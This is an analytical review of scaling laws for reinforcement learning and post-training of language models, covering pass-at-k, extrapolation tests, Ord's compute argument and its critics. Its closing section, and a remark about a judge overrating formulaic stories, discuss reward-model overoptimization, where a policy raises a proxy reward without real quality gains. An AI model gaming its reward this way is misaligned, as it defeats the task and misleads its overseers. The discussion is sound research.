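Raising per-step accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80 is a large improvement but adds only ten points to the pass rate, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 55. The number of test problems also matters. A model with a pass rate of 0.6 percent would more likely than not fail all 100 problems in a test, and so appear to have no ability.

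This effect was central to a dispute about pretrained models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jump often came from researchers' choice of measure.

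"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" re-scored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems. As model size increased, the share of fully correct answers jumped, while the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test problems, even the small models scored above chance on the original measure. The paper also found that over 92 percent of the abilities that a researcher had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two measures. One requires an exact match with the reference answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first.

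Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, showed that this does not explain every case. They trained more than 30 models and tracked accuracy on 12 tasks as the pretraining loss fell. On four tasks, including MMLU and GSM8K, models did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2. On MMLU and a set of Chinese exam questions, the threshold remained when they measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy.

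The Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, did improve before the threshold. But Du and colleagues note that a better Brier score does not always mean a model is better at the task. For example, a model that assigns all its probability to one random option out of four has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75, which is better because lower scores are better, but its predictions are no more informative about the answer.

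Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claimed only that some reported cases of emergence were artefacts. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes the same position and adds that sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures during single training runs. In post-training, a flat pass rate in small runs is therefore weak evidence that more compute won't help.

### Several attempts per problem

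Pass-at-k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. The researcher chooses k, and that choice changes the fitted scaling law.

On a single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. The average failure rate over a benchmark falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out to explain why the average follows

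−log(pass-at-k) ≈ a / k^b

with constants a and b. The reason is that problems differ in difficulty, as they did in Iyengar's MATH sample. Suppose a model solves every problem in one set with probability 50 percent, while in another set the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The pass rate for one attempt is 50 percent on both. After nine attempts it is 99.8 percent on the first set and 90 percent on the second, because the hardest problems remain unsolved. On the second set the failure rate is 1/(k + 1), a power law with an exponent of about 1.

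More generally, they prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of problems with success probability p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, so the hardest problems set the exponent. If a developer removed all problems with a success probability below some minimum, the average would eventually follow an exponential instead.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* examines the failure rates of Pythia models on 128 problems from MATH. The failure rate on individual problems fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average across problems followed a power law. The paper attributes the power law to a small share of problems with very low success rates on a single attempt. It also proposes estimating the power law's exponent, b, from the distribution of single-attempt success rates instead of fitting a line to the averages. On synthetic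 data with a known exponent, this gave about a tenth of the relative error of the line fit.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, varied pretraining compute as well. They used Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters and fitted

−log(pass-at-k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

separately for each k. On GSM8K with one attempt, E₀ was about 2, which implies that no amount of pretraining would lift the pass rate above about 14 percent. By about 100 attempts, E₀ was close to zero and the ceiling had disappeared. The exponent α rose from about 0.12 to 0.38 as k grew to 10,000. The models and the problems were the same throughout, so the ceiling and the slope depended on how many attempts counted. On the harder MATH problems, E₀ was still about 0.45 at 10,000 attempts, a ceiling of about 64 percent.

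The law predicted the largest model's performance reliably only if the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of its compute, or about a thirtieth with 10,000 attempts per problem. These results concern pretraining. Studies of reinforcement learning mostly fit the average success rate of single attempts, and their ceilings might also change if they counted a problem as solved when at least one of many attempts succeeded.

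### Whether the smooth measure is the right one

A measure that gives a smooth trend may not capture anything people care about. The number of correct digits in a sum may rise smoothly with scale, but a sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether human judgement itself has thresholds. Zheng and colleagues concede that Elo is less informative where the reward has a meaning of its own. In post-training, the pass rate on held-out training problems kept rising in some of Khatri and colleagues' runs after scores on outside tests had stalled, and Raychev and colleagues' gold judge gave high Elo ratings to stories that nearly all opened with the same line.

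The best answer to the objection is that a developer can forecast the smooth measure and convert the result to a pass rate. Suppose the error per step in the ten-step example halves with every tenfold increase in compute, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 percent, so the pass rate rises from about 35 to 60 to 78 percent. Repeating the last gain in pass rate would give a forecast of about 95 percent for the next tenfold increase. Forecasting an error of 1.25 percent per step and converting it gives 88 percent, which is correct if the pattern continues.

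The conversion can fail when one step is much less reliable than the others. If nine steps always succeed and the tenth succeeds only one time in ten, the average accuracy per step is 91 percent. The formula predicts a pass rate of 39 percent, but the true rate is 10 percent. A developer who tracked only the average would see steady progress while one missing skill kept the pass rate low.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues forecast pass-at-k from a smooth measure, the probability each model gave to the reference solutions, and compared the results with forecasts from compute. On GSM8K, the fitted constants of the law based on this probability stayed stable even when they came from models with about 1/100,000 of the largest model's compute. Yet its forecasts of the pass rate were about as accurate as those of the law based on compute, slightly better for small k and slightly worse for large k.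 Stable constants are therefore not enough to show that a forecast of the pass rate will be accurate. On MATH, the exponent was stable over only about a 100-fold range of compute.

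## How far the fits can be extrapolated

A smooth measure makes a curve easier to fit, but developers want to know what happens at scales nobody has run. The only direct evidence of whether a curve holds at larger scales comes from fitting it to smaller runs and comparing its forecast with a larger one. The table lists these tests for the main studies. An extrapolation ratio of 1 means no test went beyond the fitted data.

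| Study | What grows | Fitted range | Tested up to | Ratio | Formula fixed before the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, best-of-n | samples per prompt | up to 1,000 | 60,000 | 60 | yes |
| Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning | KL divergence | early part of each run | later part of the same runs | not comparable | no |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8B model | GPU-hours | 1,500 to 50,000 | 100,000 | 2 | unclear |
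| Khatri and colleagues, 8B variants | GPU-hours | 1,500 to 8,000 | 16,000 | 2 | unclear |
| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | GPU-hours | up to 16,000 | 45,000 | 2.8 | unclear |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | training steps | up to 200 | 350 | 1.75 | yes, two rival formulas |
| Tan and colleagues | parameters | 0.5 to 32 billion | 72 billion | 2.25 | unclear |
| Zheng and colleagues, hyperparameters | operations | 10^14 to 10^16 | 10^17 | 10 | yes, from earlier work |
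| Zheng and colleagues, Elo | operations | 10^15 to 10^17 | 10^19 | 100 | unclear at 10^18, yes at 10^19 |
| Aouad and colleagues | comparisons | 600 to 300,000 | no further test | 1 | no test |
| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO | KL divergence | all runs | no further test | 1 | no test |
| Cheng, Xie and colleagues | sampled attempts | all budgets | no further test | 1 | no test |
| Raychev and colleagues | policy and judge size | 0.6 to 8 billion, 0.6 to 14 billion | no further test | 1 | no test |
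| Chen and colleagues | judge size | 7 to 32 billion | no further test | 1 | no test |

The last column matters because researchers who have already seen the large run can unintentionally pick a formula that happens to match it. Khatri and colleagues compared their S-curve with a power law on the 100,000-hour run itself, and one of the ranges they fitted the power law to ended at 60,000 hours, past their forecast's cut-off. Zheng and colleagues compared Elo with mean return at 10^18 operations, the same budget they used to test the Elo line. They also rated all the agents in one league, so the ratings of the smaller agents in the fit depended partly on comparisons with the larger agents in the test. Their run at 10^19 is closer to a true forecast, because they chose the model size using laws they had already fitted.

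The ratio does not account for the width of the fitted range, but counting doublings within and beyond that range does. The 100,000-hour run went one doubling of compute beyond a fit spanning five. The shorter runs of the 8-billion-parameter model went one doubling beyond a fit spanning 2.4, and Scout went 1.5 beyond a fit spanning 3.4. Tan and colleagues went 1.2 doublings of model size beyond a fit spanning six. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n test went six doublings beyond a fit spanning ten. Zheng and colleagues' Elo test went nearly seven beyond a fit spanning nearly seven, the longest extrapolation in the table by this count.

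A forecast's starting point also matters. In all three of Khatri and colleagues' tests, the fitted curves imply that the models had already made about 90 percent or more of their total gain when the forecast began. Cheng, Huang and colleagues began their forecasts while some scores were still rising, and neither of their two formulas gave the best forecast for every score.

### Two formulas that fit the same data

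A close fit may not show which formula is right. For Aouad and colleagues' smallest proxy with clean labels, R² was 0.992 for √log M and 0.990 for log M. Their significance test gave an adjusted p-value of 1.000 for the difference, so the data give no reason to prefer either formula.

The natural logarithm of M rises from 6.40 at 600 comparisons to 12.61 at 300,000, and would reach 21.82 at 3 billion. The square roots are 2.53, 3.55 and 4.67. If the gold reward follows √log M, going from 300,000 to 3 billion comparisons therefore adds 1.12/1.02, or 1.10 times the gain over the measured range. If it follows log M, the further gain is 9.21/6.21, or 1.48 times. The table gives the same calculation for smaller increases:

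| Comparisons | Multiple of the largest dataset | Further gain, √log M | Further gain, log M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 10 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 30 million | 100 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 300 million | 1,000 | 0.85 | 1.11 |
| 3 billion | 10,000 | 1.10 | 1.48 |

A dataset of 3 billion comparisons is conceivable. It would cost $30 million to $60 million at the one to two cents that Banerjee and colleagues estimate per synthetic comparison, and the two formulas' predictions for a dataset of that size differ by a third.

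R² is not enough to choose between √log M and log M because the two curves have nearly the same shape over the fitted range. The ten models in the fit are evenly spaced in √log M. If their rewards followed √log M exactly, a straight line in log M would still have an R² of about 0.998. The real points scatter around the fitted curve by about 3 percent of the total rise, which is enough to hide the difference. At 3 million comparisons the two forecasts differ by 7 percent of that rise, a little over twice the scatter, so a dataset ten times larger is about the smallest that could distinguish them. A gold model can easily label that many pairs.

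Aouad and colleagues derived √log M from a model of selection before testing it, so their argument for it doesn't depend on the fit. But the derivation assumes normally distributed rewards. For an exponential distribution, which has a heavier upper tail, the expected maximum of n draws grows as log n instead of √log n. The right formula therefore depends on how common exceptionally good responses are, which few studies measure.

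### Too few sizes

Data can test a fit only if there are more data points than constants. Chen and colleagues fit a line, which has two constants, to three judge sizes, so they have only one extra point.

A line fitted to the judges' average scores (73.9, 77.8 and 81.2) against the logarithm of their size has an R² of 0.992, the same as Aouad and colleagues' fit, and predicts a score of 85 at 72 billion parameters. That prediction is very uncertain because the line is fitted to only three points. Its 95 percent prediction interval extends 12.7 standard errors to either side, compared with 3.2 for a line through five points. If the errors are independent and normal, the interval runs from about 74 to 96. The lower end is below the 32-billion-parameter judge's score, so the data are compatible with a larger judge doing much worse.

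Zheng and colleagues fitted their line for Elo to results at five budgets, with ten training runs for every model size at each budget. Five points are three more than a line needs, and each is much less noisy than a single run.

### R² on the data used for the fit

Raychev and colleagues' fit has an R² of 95.2 percent, but it only summarizes the runs it was fitted to. There is a sign in the data that one of its slopes is too steep for forecasting.

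According to the fit, each doubling of an answer-only judge's size adds 136 Elo points. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, enlarging the judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the rating from 1,467 to 1,630, or about 90 points per doubling. For a 32-billion-parameter judge, the fitted slope predicts a further gain of about 160 points, while the slope between the 4- and 14-billion-parameter judges predicts about 110. Each configuration ran only once, so the apparent flattening could be noise. But a high R² doesn't rule out real flattening, because the fit averages over the whole grid, where most of the variation is between small and large models.

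The formula's typical error was 51 points on the runs used to fit it, and a fit usually does worse on new runs. To estimate how much worse without new training runs, researchers can leave out each configuration in turn, refit the formula to the rest, and forecast the one left out. The test would be especially informative for the grid's 8-billion-parameter policy, because leaving it out turns the forecast into an extrapolation.

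### Dropped points

Researchers often leave out the smallest runs, and can have good reasons to. Khatri and colleagues skip the first 1,500 GPU-hours, a threshold they call a heuristic and chose empirically. They compare this with pretraining, where the loss drops sharply before it settles into a power law. They cite *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling laws by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), for both that pattern and the practice of skipping the smallest budgets.

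A cut-off like this is harmless if the forecast barely depends on it. That is true of Khatri and colleagues' S-curve but not of the power law. Starting the S-curve fit at 0, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours in the first half of their longest run gave the same asymptote and an exponent B of 1.70, 1.70 and 1.67. The fit uses only about 75 measurements, so each one has some influence.

Zheng and colleagues left the 10^14 budget out of the hyperparameter fit for Craftax for a different reason, a reversal there in which the smaller model did better for a while. If the cause is a switch from one skill to another, as they suspect, the excluded point reflects a real effect that the law can't represent. The game has further levels, and another change of skill could disturb the trend at a larger budget. The forecasts up to 10^19 operations were reasonably accurate, so no such reversal upset them, but the fit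 can't predict when another might occur.

### Settings tuned at one scale

If researchers tune their hyperparameters at a single compute budget, the settings become less suitable as compute grows. The fitted curve can still look smooth, but it mixes the effect of scale with the effect of poor settings. Kaplan and colleagues' learning-rate schedule distorted their pretraining law in this way.

Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by using a lot of compute. For each of seven budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 operations, they tried 49 combinations of learning rate and batch size on four model sizes. Noise can make the wrong combination look best, so they resampled the random seeds and fitted their laws to every combination that scored best in at least one resample. They took the general approach from *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), a pretraining study by Bi, Chen and colleagues. That study instead counted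 every setting within 0.25 percent of the lowest loss as near-optimal. Such a threshold makes sense for a loss but is hard to choose for game scores, which can jump.

The best batch size grew as C^0.39 in Starpilot and C^0.26 in Craftax. By these fits, a hundred times the compute makes the best batch 6.0 times larger in Starpilot and 3.3 times larger in Craftax. A team that tuned the batch size at 10^17 operations and kept it at 10^19 would have trained its largest agents with batches far below the fitted optimum, and would probably have concluded that returns to compute diminish faster than they do.

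Studies of language models rarely do this much tuning. Khatri and colleagues selected ScaleRL's components in runs of up to about 4,000 GPU-hours and tested them again at 16,000. The final run was 25 times longer than the early experiments, and there is no evidence that the same choices were best at that length. When the team compared loss functions, the clipping range recommended by GSPO's developers did not work well for the team's 8-billion-parameter model, and the team had to widen it by more than a factor of ten. Without that search, they would have ranked GSPO too low, and more compute in the fit would not have revealed the mistake.

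### Gold and proxy from one family

When the gold model and the proxies come from the same family, they tend to make the same mistakes, and the gold model's scores don't reveal these mistakes at any scale. Suppose that doubling the judge's size improves a policy's stories by 60 Elo points according to human readers, but also pushes them towards a style that the gold model overrates by 40 points. The measured slope would be 100 points per doubling. More runs and larger judges would make that estimate more precise, but they could not separate the improvement human readers see from the gold model's error.

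Gao and colleagues used only GPT-3 models, and Raychev and colleagues used only Qwen3 models. Raychev and colleagues also validated the gold judge and the proxies on the same 1,000 pairs of stories, and took the prompts for validating the policies from those pairs, so the three validations are not independent.

Aouad and colleagues did better in this respect by using a gold model based on Llama and proxies based on Qwen3. But reward models from different developers may still share biases, such as favoring long answers, because they learn from similar preference data. Relabeling the final responses with a second gold model from another family would show how much a slope depends on the first one, without any new training.

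### A change of recipe

Each fit describes one training recipe, and researchers change recipes faster than they fit new laws. For Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, the forecast from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours covered a rise of at most three percentage points. Increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 answers raised the asymptote by 3.5 points, and fixing a numerical mismatch in an early version of the recipe raised it by nine. Anyone predicting the result of another group's training run is therefore less certain about the recipe than about the curve.

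Whether a run's curve can be extrapolated sometimes depends on the training recipe, because some recipes become unstable. When Khatri and colleagues tested rival recipes, the run based on MiniMax's matched its forecast, but the one based on DeepSeek's broke down. In their early experiments, the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, compared with about 5,000 with a different clipping limit, 6,000 with more precise arithmetic and 7,000 with the CISPO loss. A curve fitted to the first 3,000 hours of any of these runs would not have revealed the later instability.

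A ceiling estimated for one training recipe is a poor guide to what reinforcement learning can achieve, since a competitor may find a change to the recipe that raises it.

### From the fitted measure to the task

A forecast that is accurate for the fitted measure may still be wrong about the skill a developer cares about. Khatri and colleagues measure performance on held-out training problems because, they argue, the outside benchmarks mainly used in earlier comparisons of reinforcement learning methods may not be the right measure for studying predictable scaling. This is a sensible way to get a clean law, but the law doesn't cover the step from held-out problems to other tasks. They report a correlation between the two and leave a full account to future work.

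The evidence on that last step is mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues' forecasts were more reliable for mathematics than for coding and planning, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues' pretraining law needed data from models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For reward models, Raychev and colleagues cite three earlier studies, including *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), all of which found that accuracy on a fixed benchmark can be a poor predictor of the policy that a reward model trains. Even a smooth, well-tested curve of judge accuracy against size therefore forecasts only how well a model judges, not how good the resulting policy will be.

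### The distance to frontier runs

The best public reference point for a leading developer's reinforcement learning budget is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which used 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Khatri and colleagues' longest run used the same number of hours on newer GB200 chips. An academic-style study has therefore caught up with a leading open model of early 2025 in compute, but the model in its longest run has 8 billion parameters, compared with R1-Zero's 671 billion.

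Later models used more. But the tenfold rise from o1 to o3, and a similar leap that Khatri and colleagues cite from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4, are ratios without a number of GPU-hours, so any estimate of the distance has to start from an assumption:

| Assumed reinforcement learning budget | GPU-hours | Ratio to the 50,000 hours in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Same as DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 | 2 |
| Ten times that | 1 million | 20 |
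| As much as R1-Zero's pretraining | 2.7 million | 53 |
| A hundred times R1-Zero | 10 million | 200 |

The third row is calculated from the figure that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75 percent as much compute as its pretraining. The ratios are calculated as if an H800 hour equaled a GB200 hour, which makes them somewhat too high. Estimating the ratio for a model released in 2026 would also require guessing how much budgets have grown since these comparisons. Even the second row's ratio of 20 is about seven times the Scout run's 2.8, the largest compute ratio that these studies tested for reinforcement learning on language models.

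At 1 million GPU-hours, the fitted curve puts the 8-billion-parameter model at more than 99.9 percent of its total gain, so the forecast is essentially the asymptote, and any error in the asymptote becomes an equal error in the forecast. The longest run made 7,400 updates, each using 16 answers to each of 128 problems, which amounts to about 18 passes through the roughly 52,000 training problems. A run ten times as long would make about 180 passes. Tan and colleagues saw overfitting at 100 repeats of a small problem set. A frontier developer would add new problems well before that point, and the fit doesn't show how new problems would change the asymptote.

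### Checks for a new study

A reader can apply most of the following checks with the numbers that a paper prints:

1. Divide the largest tested scale by the largest scale in the fit, then count the doublings on each side. If the paper has no run beyond the fit, treat its law as a description of the data.
2. Find out whether the researchers chose the formula, the measure and the cut-off before they saw the test run. A forecast published before the large run finished is the best evidence.
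3. Subtract the number of fitted constants from the number of data points. With one or two points to spare, ignore R² and look for a prediction interval.
4. Fit a rival formula with the same number of constants. The test is informative only if the two forecasts differ by more than the scatter between repeated runs at the tested scale.
5. Remove the earliest points and refit, then do the same with the latest ones. A ceiling that moves a lot is a guess. If the paper includes the data, fit the first half and forecast the second.
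6. Check whether the researchers retuned the learning rate, the batch size and the number of attempts at each scale, and whether they gave rival methods the same care.
7. Look up which models produced the gold scores, the proxies and the policies. If they share a family, look for a second judge from another family, or for people.
8. Compare the size of the forecast gain with the effect of changing the recipe. When a different loss function matters more than ten times the compute, the law can help to plan the next run of that recipe but cannot predict another developer's model.
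9. Look for a score on a task outside the training collection, measured at the largest scale and not only at the small ones.

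## Whether post-training follows scaling laws at all

The claim that post-training "scales" can mean three different things. The first is that results within one run follow a smooth curve, so a developer can forecast the end of the run from its beginning. The second is that a law holds across sizes, so the developer can forecast a larger model or budget from smaller ones. The third is that a law holds even when the recipe changes, for example when someone changes the loss function or the training problems. Only this third kind of law could predict another developer's next model. Much of the disagreement about reinforcement learning comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

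### What the developers plotted

The best-known evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its first reasoning model, o1. Both plot the share of AIME problems that o1 solved in a single attempt against compute on a logarithmic axis, one for the compute used in training and the other for the compute used to answer. Accuracy rises steadily in both. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes and wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those of pretraining.

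OpenAI (2025) reported another tenfold increase in both training compute and inference-time reasoning for its next model, o3, with clear gains from each, and compared this with the trend in GPT pretraining. A chart in the launch video shows the AIME score rising from about 26 to 88 percent as training compute grows by four orders of magnitude, three during o1's training and one more during o3's.

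Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a broader claim in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks as well as in mathematics contests. "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training," he said, though he gave no figures.

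The o1 training chart is evidence for a smooth curve within one run. The o3 chart connects two models, so it comes closer to showing a scaling law across compute budgets, but it covers only one developer's models on one exam, AIME. AIME can't measure much further progress, because o4-mini, a smaller model, solved 99.5 percent of the 2025 problems when it could run Python code, according to the o3 announcement. Measuring the effect of the next tenfold increase in compute therefore requires a harder test, and a 15-point gain on that test may not be comparable to a 15-point gain on AIME.

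### Ord's reading of the same charts

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), argues from OpenAI's o1 charts that reinforcement learning scales badly. He found a version of the charts with numbers on the axes, which shows that each covers a 100-fold range of compute. Over that range, the score rises from about 20 to 80 percent with more inference compute, but from about 33 to 66 percent with more reinforcement learning compute. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so a gain that takes 100 times the inference compute takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

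The figure of 10,000 is rounded but fairly robust. If the training line is straight, it rises 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 4,300 times the compute. Ord presumes that the line is the middle of an S-curve. If that curve runs from 0 to 100 percent, the same two readings give about 11,000 times. The o3 chart gives about 7,400 times with a straight line and 4,500 with an S-curve.

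The inference side of the comparison applies only to longer chains of thought. When OpenAI instead took a majority vote over 64 attempts, o1's score on AIME 2024 rose from 74 to 83 percent, below the roughly 97 percent that an S-curve through the inference chart would suggest for 64 times the compute.

Ord checks his estimate against later models. If ten times the reinforcement learning is worth about three times the inference, o3 should match o1 with a third of the tokens, and OpenAI's charts show roughly that. GPT-5 also matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on software tasks and science questions. This result fits his estimate if GPT-5 had ten times o3's reinforcement learning compute, but Ord infers that figure from the pattern, so that comparison is partly circular. Better training data or algorithms could have produced the same reduction in tokens.

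He then estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute would match the gain from one GPT generation. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Two earlier estimates, one of them from the Hex-playing agents, equate 100 times the training compute with 1,000 times the inference compute. He again doubles the orders of magnitude, from three to six, which gives 1,000,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

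Developers could ignore this inefficiency while reinforcement learning was a small part of the budget. The table shows the cost of each tenfold increase, with pretraining compute set to 1:

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

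Ord estimates that each row gives the same improvement as tripling the inference. A chart from xAI suggests that its Grok 4 model had reached the third row by July 2025. In November 2025, Ord thought that the other leading developers were not far behind, and that one or two more tenfold increases would end cheap scaling. Further gains would then have to come mostly from longer chains of thought, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

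### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning improves performance largely by making longer answers useful, but doubts Ord's figure of 10,000. It objects that Ord estimated the slopes from a few data points, and that a better algorithm can change a slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice GRPO's. The comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, and the GRPO run later broke down, so part of the gap may come from instability.

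The objection still matters because the slope determines an exponent. If a better recipe made OpenAI's training line twice as steep, the 10,000 would fall to 100 and the 1,000,000 to 1,000. Epoch AI thinks developers had little reason to optimize reinforcement learning while it was cheap, and that the slope has probably improved since.

Epoch AI also expects high inference costs to be temporary. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve about 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same share, at roughly a third of the cost. This answers Ord's worry about the price of a given capability, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning compute has become more productive, since smaller models trained on larger models' reasoning and more efficient software also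 cut costs.

An online commenter raised another objection to an earlier version of Ord's essay, *How well does RL scale?* (2025). Ord had linked the poor scaling to how little information reinforcement learning provides, which he puts at less than a ten-thousandth of what pretraining provides per unit of compute. The commenter pointed out that a constant disadvantage of this kind shifts a curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without flattening it. The curve flattens only if the disadvantage grows during training.

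Compute per training step can grow because answers get longer. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit of information per answer, however long the answer is. Ord notes that in DeepSeek's training of R1, the average answer grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the steps then rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute.

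Ord agreed that this could be part of the explanation but was unsure how much. The commenter guessed that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same gain, while Ord's estimate implies 3 times as many. A GPT-sized gain would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times the compute, instead of 1,000,000. The commenter also expected the slope to improve once developers spend more on training problems, because overfitting to too few problems may cause part of the shortfall.

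Other participants in the discussion argued that Ord's exchange rate leaves out the main purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to raise the level at which extra inference stops helping. One asked whether Grok 4's pretrained version could match the finished model if given 100 times the inference compute. Epoch AI likewise writes that earlier models could not do some tasks no matter how much inference they used. No exchange rate exists for those tasks, so Ord's figure applies to tasks that a model can already partly solve and gives little indication of which new tasks further training would make possible.

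### The missing public trend

Patel had made the sceptical case on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that people use the prestige of pretraining's clean trend to justify optimistic forecasts about reinforcement learning, for which "we have no well fit publicly known trend". He cited Ord's figure of 1,000,000 as the result of piecing together the public data. Two months later he told Amodei that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law, and Amodei replied in part with his remark about log-linear gains.

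Amodei's fuller answer was about the breadth of the training data. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of texts and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the web and generalized much better. He expects a similar improvement as reinforcement learning moves from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. If he is right, two developers with equal compute but different collections of tasks would get different curves, and a law based only on compute would describe neither reliably.

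Khatri and colleagues had already published a well-fitted curve when Patel wrote his essay, but it predicts only the rest of a single run. Tan and colleagues' law covers several model sizes, but it predicts only the slope of a larger model's progress, and only for one recipe. These studies address Patel's complaint for single runs and partly for model sizes, but he was asking for a trend across model generations, and nobody has published one. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues still wrote that reinforcement learning "has yet to find a guiding principle for predictable scaling", and the reversal they saw in Craftax led them to doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

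The shapes of the public curves also suggest that performance follows different trends within a single run and across a series of models. An S-curve with the constants of the standard ScaleRL run goes from 10 to 90 percent of its total gain as compute grows about tenfold. An S-curve with limits of 0 and 100 percent, drawn through the end points of OpenAI's o3 chart, would need about 600,000-fold growth in compute for the same rise. The tests and models differ, but the gap is too large to be explained by noise.

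OpenAI's line may connect several steep curves, as each new model brought new problems and a better recipe. The line would then reflect the pace of a research programme in which compute was only one of the things that changed. Alternatively, a large model trained on many kinds of problem may learn different skills at different times, so that many steep curves add up to a gentle one. Under the first explanation, ten times the compute with an unchanged recipe would soon stop helping, while under the second the gentle rise could continue.

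In Khatri and colleagues' fits, changing the recipe altered more than the curve's position along the compute axis. Their variant with DAPO's loss reached about the same asymptote with a lower exponent, while a larger batch changed the asymptote, the exponent and the midpoint. If only the position had changed, the law would have survived in a weaker sense, and a developer would need only one short run to find the shift. The curve stayed S-shaped under these changes, but a developer can't forecast a score from the shape without knowing the new constants.

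Pretraining doesn't fully meet this standard either, since correcting the learning-rate schedule changed the recommended model size. But Patel's contrast is still fair, because pretraining had a common measure over many orders of magnitude.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that scaling laws hold when the reward comes from a learned model. Gao and colleagues' laws express the gold reward as a function of KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the proxy reward can rise without any gain in true quality, even when the KL divergence is small. The paper treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, as in regressional Goodhart, and its result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error is light-tailed if the chance of it exceeding t falls at least exponentially as t grows, as in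 a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if that chance falls more slowly than any exponential.

For a heavy-tailed error, a policy exists that has as high an average proxy reward as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof moves a little probability to responses with extreme errors. Suppose that the policy gives responses with errors above t a total probability of 10/t. The average error then rises by about 10 or more, whatever t is, and the cost in KL divergence depends on how rare such responses were at the start. The table compares an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t² and one that follows a standard normal distribution:

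| Errors above | Share of responses | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 500 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 50,000 nats |

When the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, the policy reaches the same proxy reward with less and less KL divergence. If those errors are also independent of quality, the responses it favours are no better than average, so true quality stays where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound.

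They found the same split for a policy that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which resembles best-of-n. With heavy-tailed errors, average quality returns to that of the starting policy as the threshold rises. A moderate threshold does favour better responses, so quality first rises and then falls, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But their best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), falls without limit, while the heavy-tailed model levels off at the starting quality. The two could therefore agree around the peak but predict very different quality beyond it.

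The theorem doesn't contradict a law for the gold reward near d = 0, where the gold reward is close to its starting value anyway. But it implies that the law's coefficients don't depend on KL divergence alone. A policy that diverges slightly by favoring responses with extreme reward-model errors would have an α near zero, while a policy at the same distance that favors better responses would have a larger one. A law in KL divergence therefore describes the path that a particular optimizer takes against a particular reward model. A KL limit wouldn't stop training before the proxy reward soared, because the divergence would still be small.

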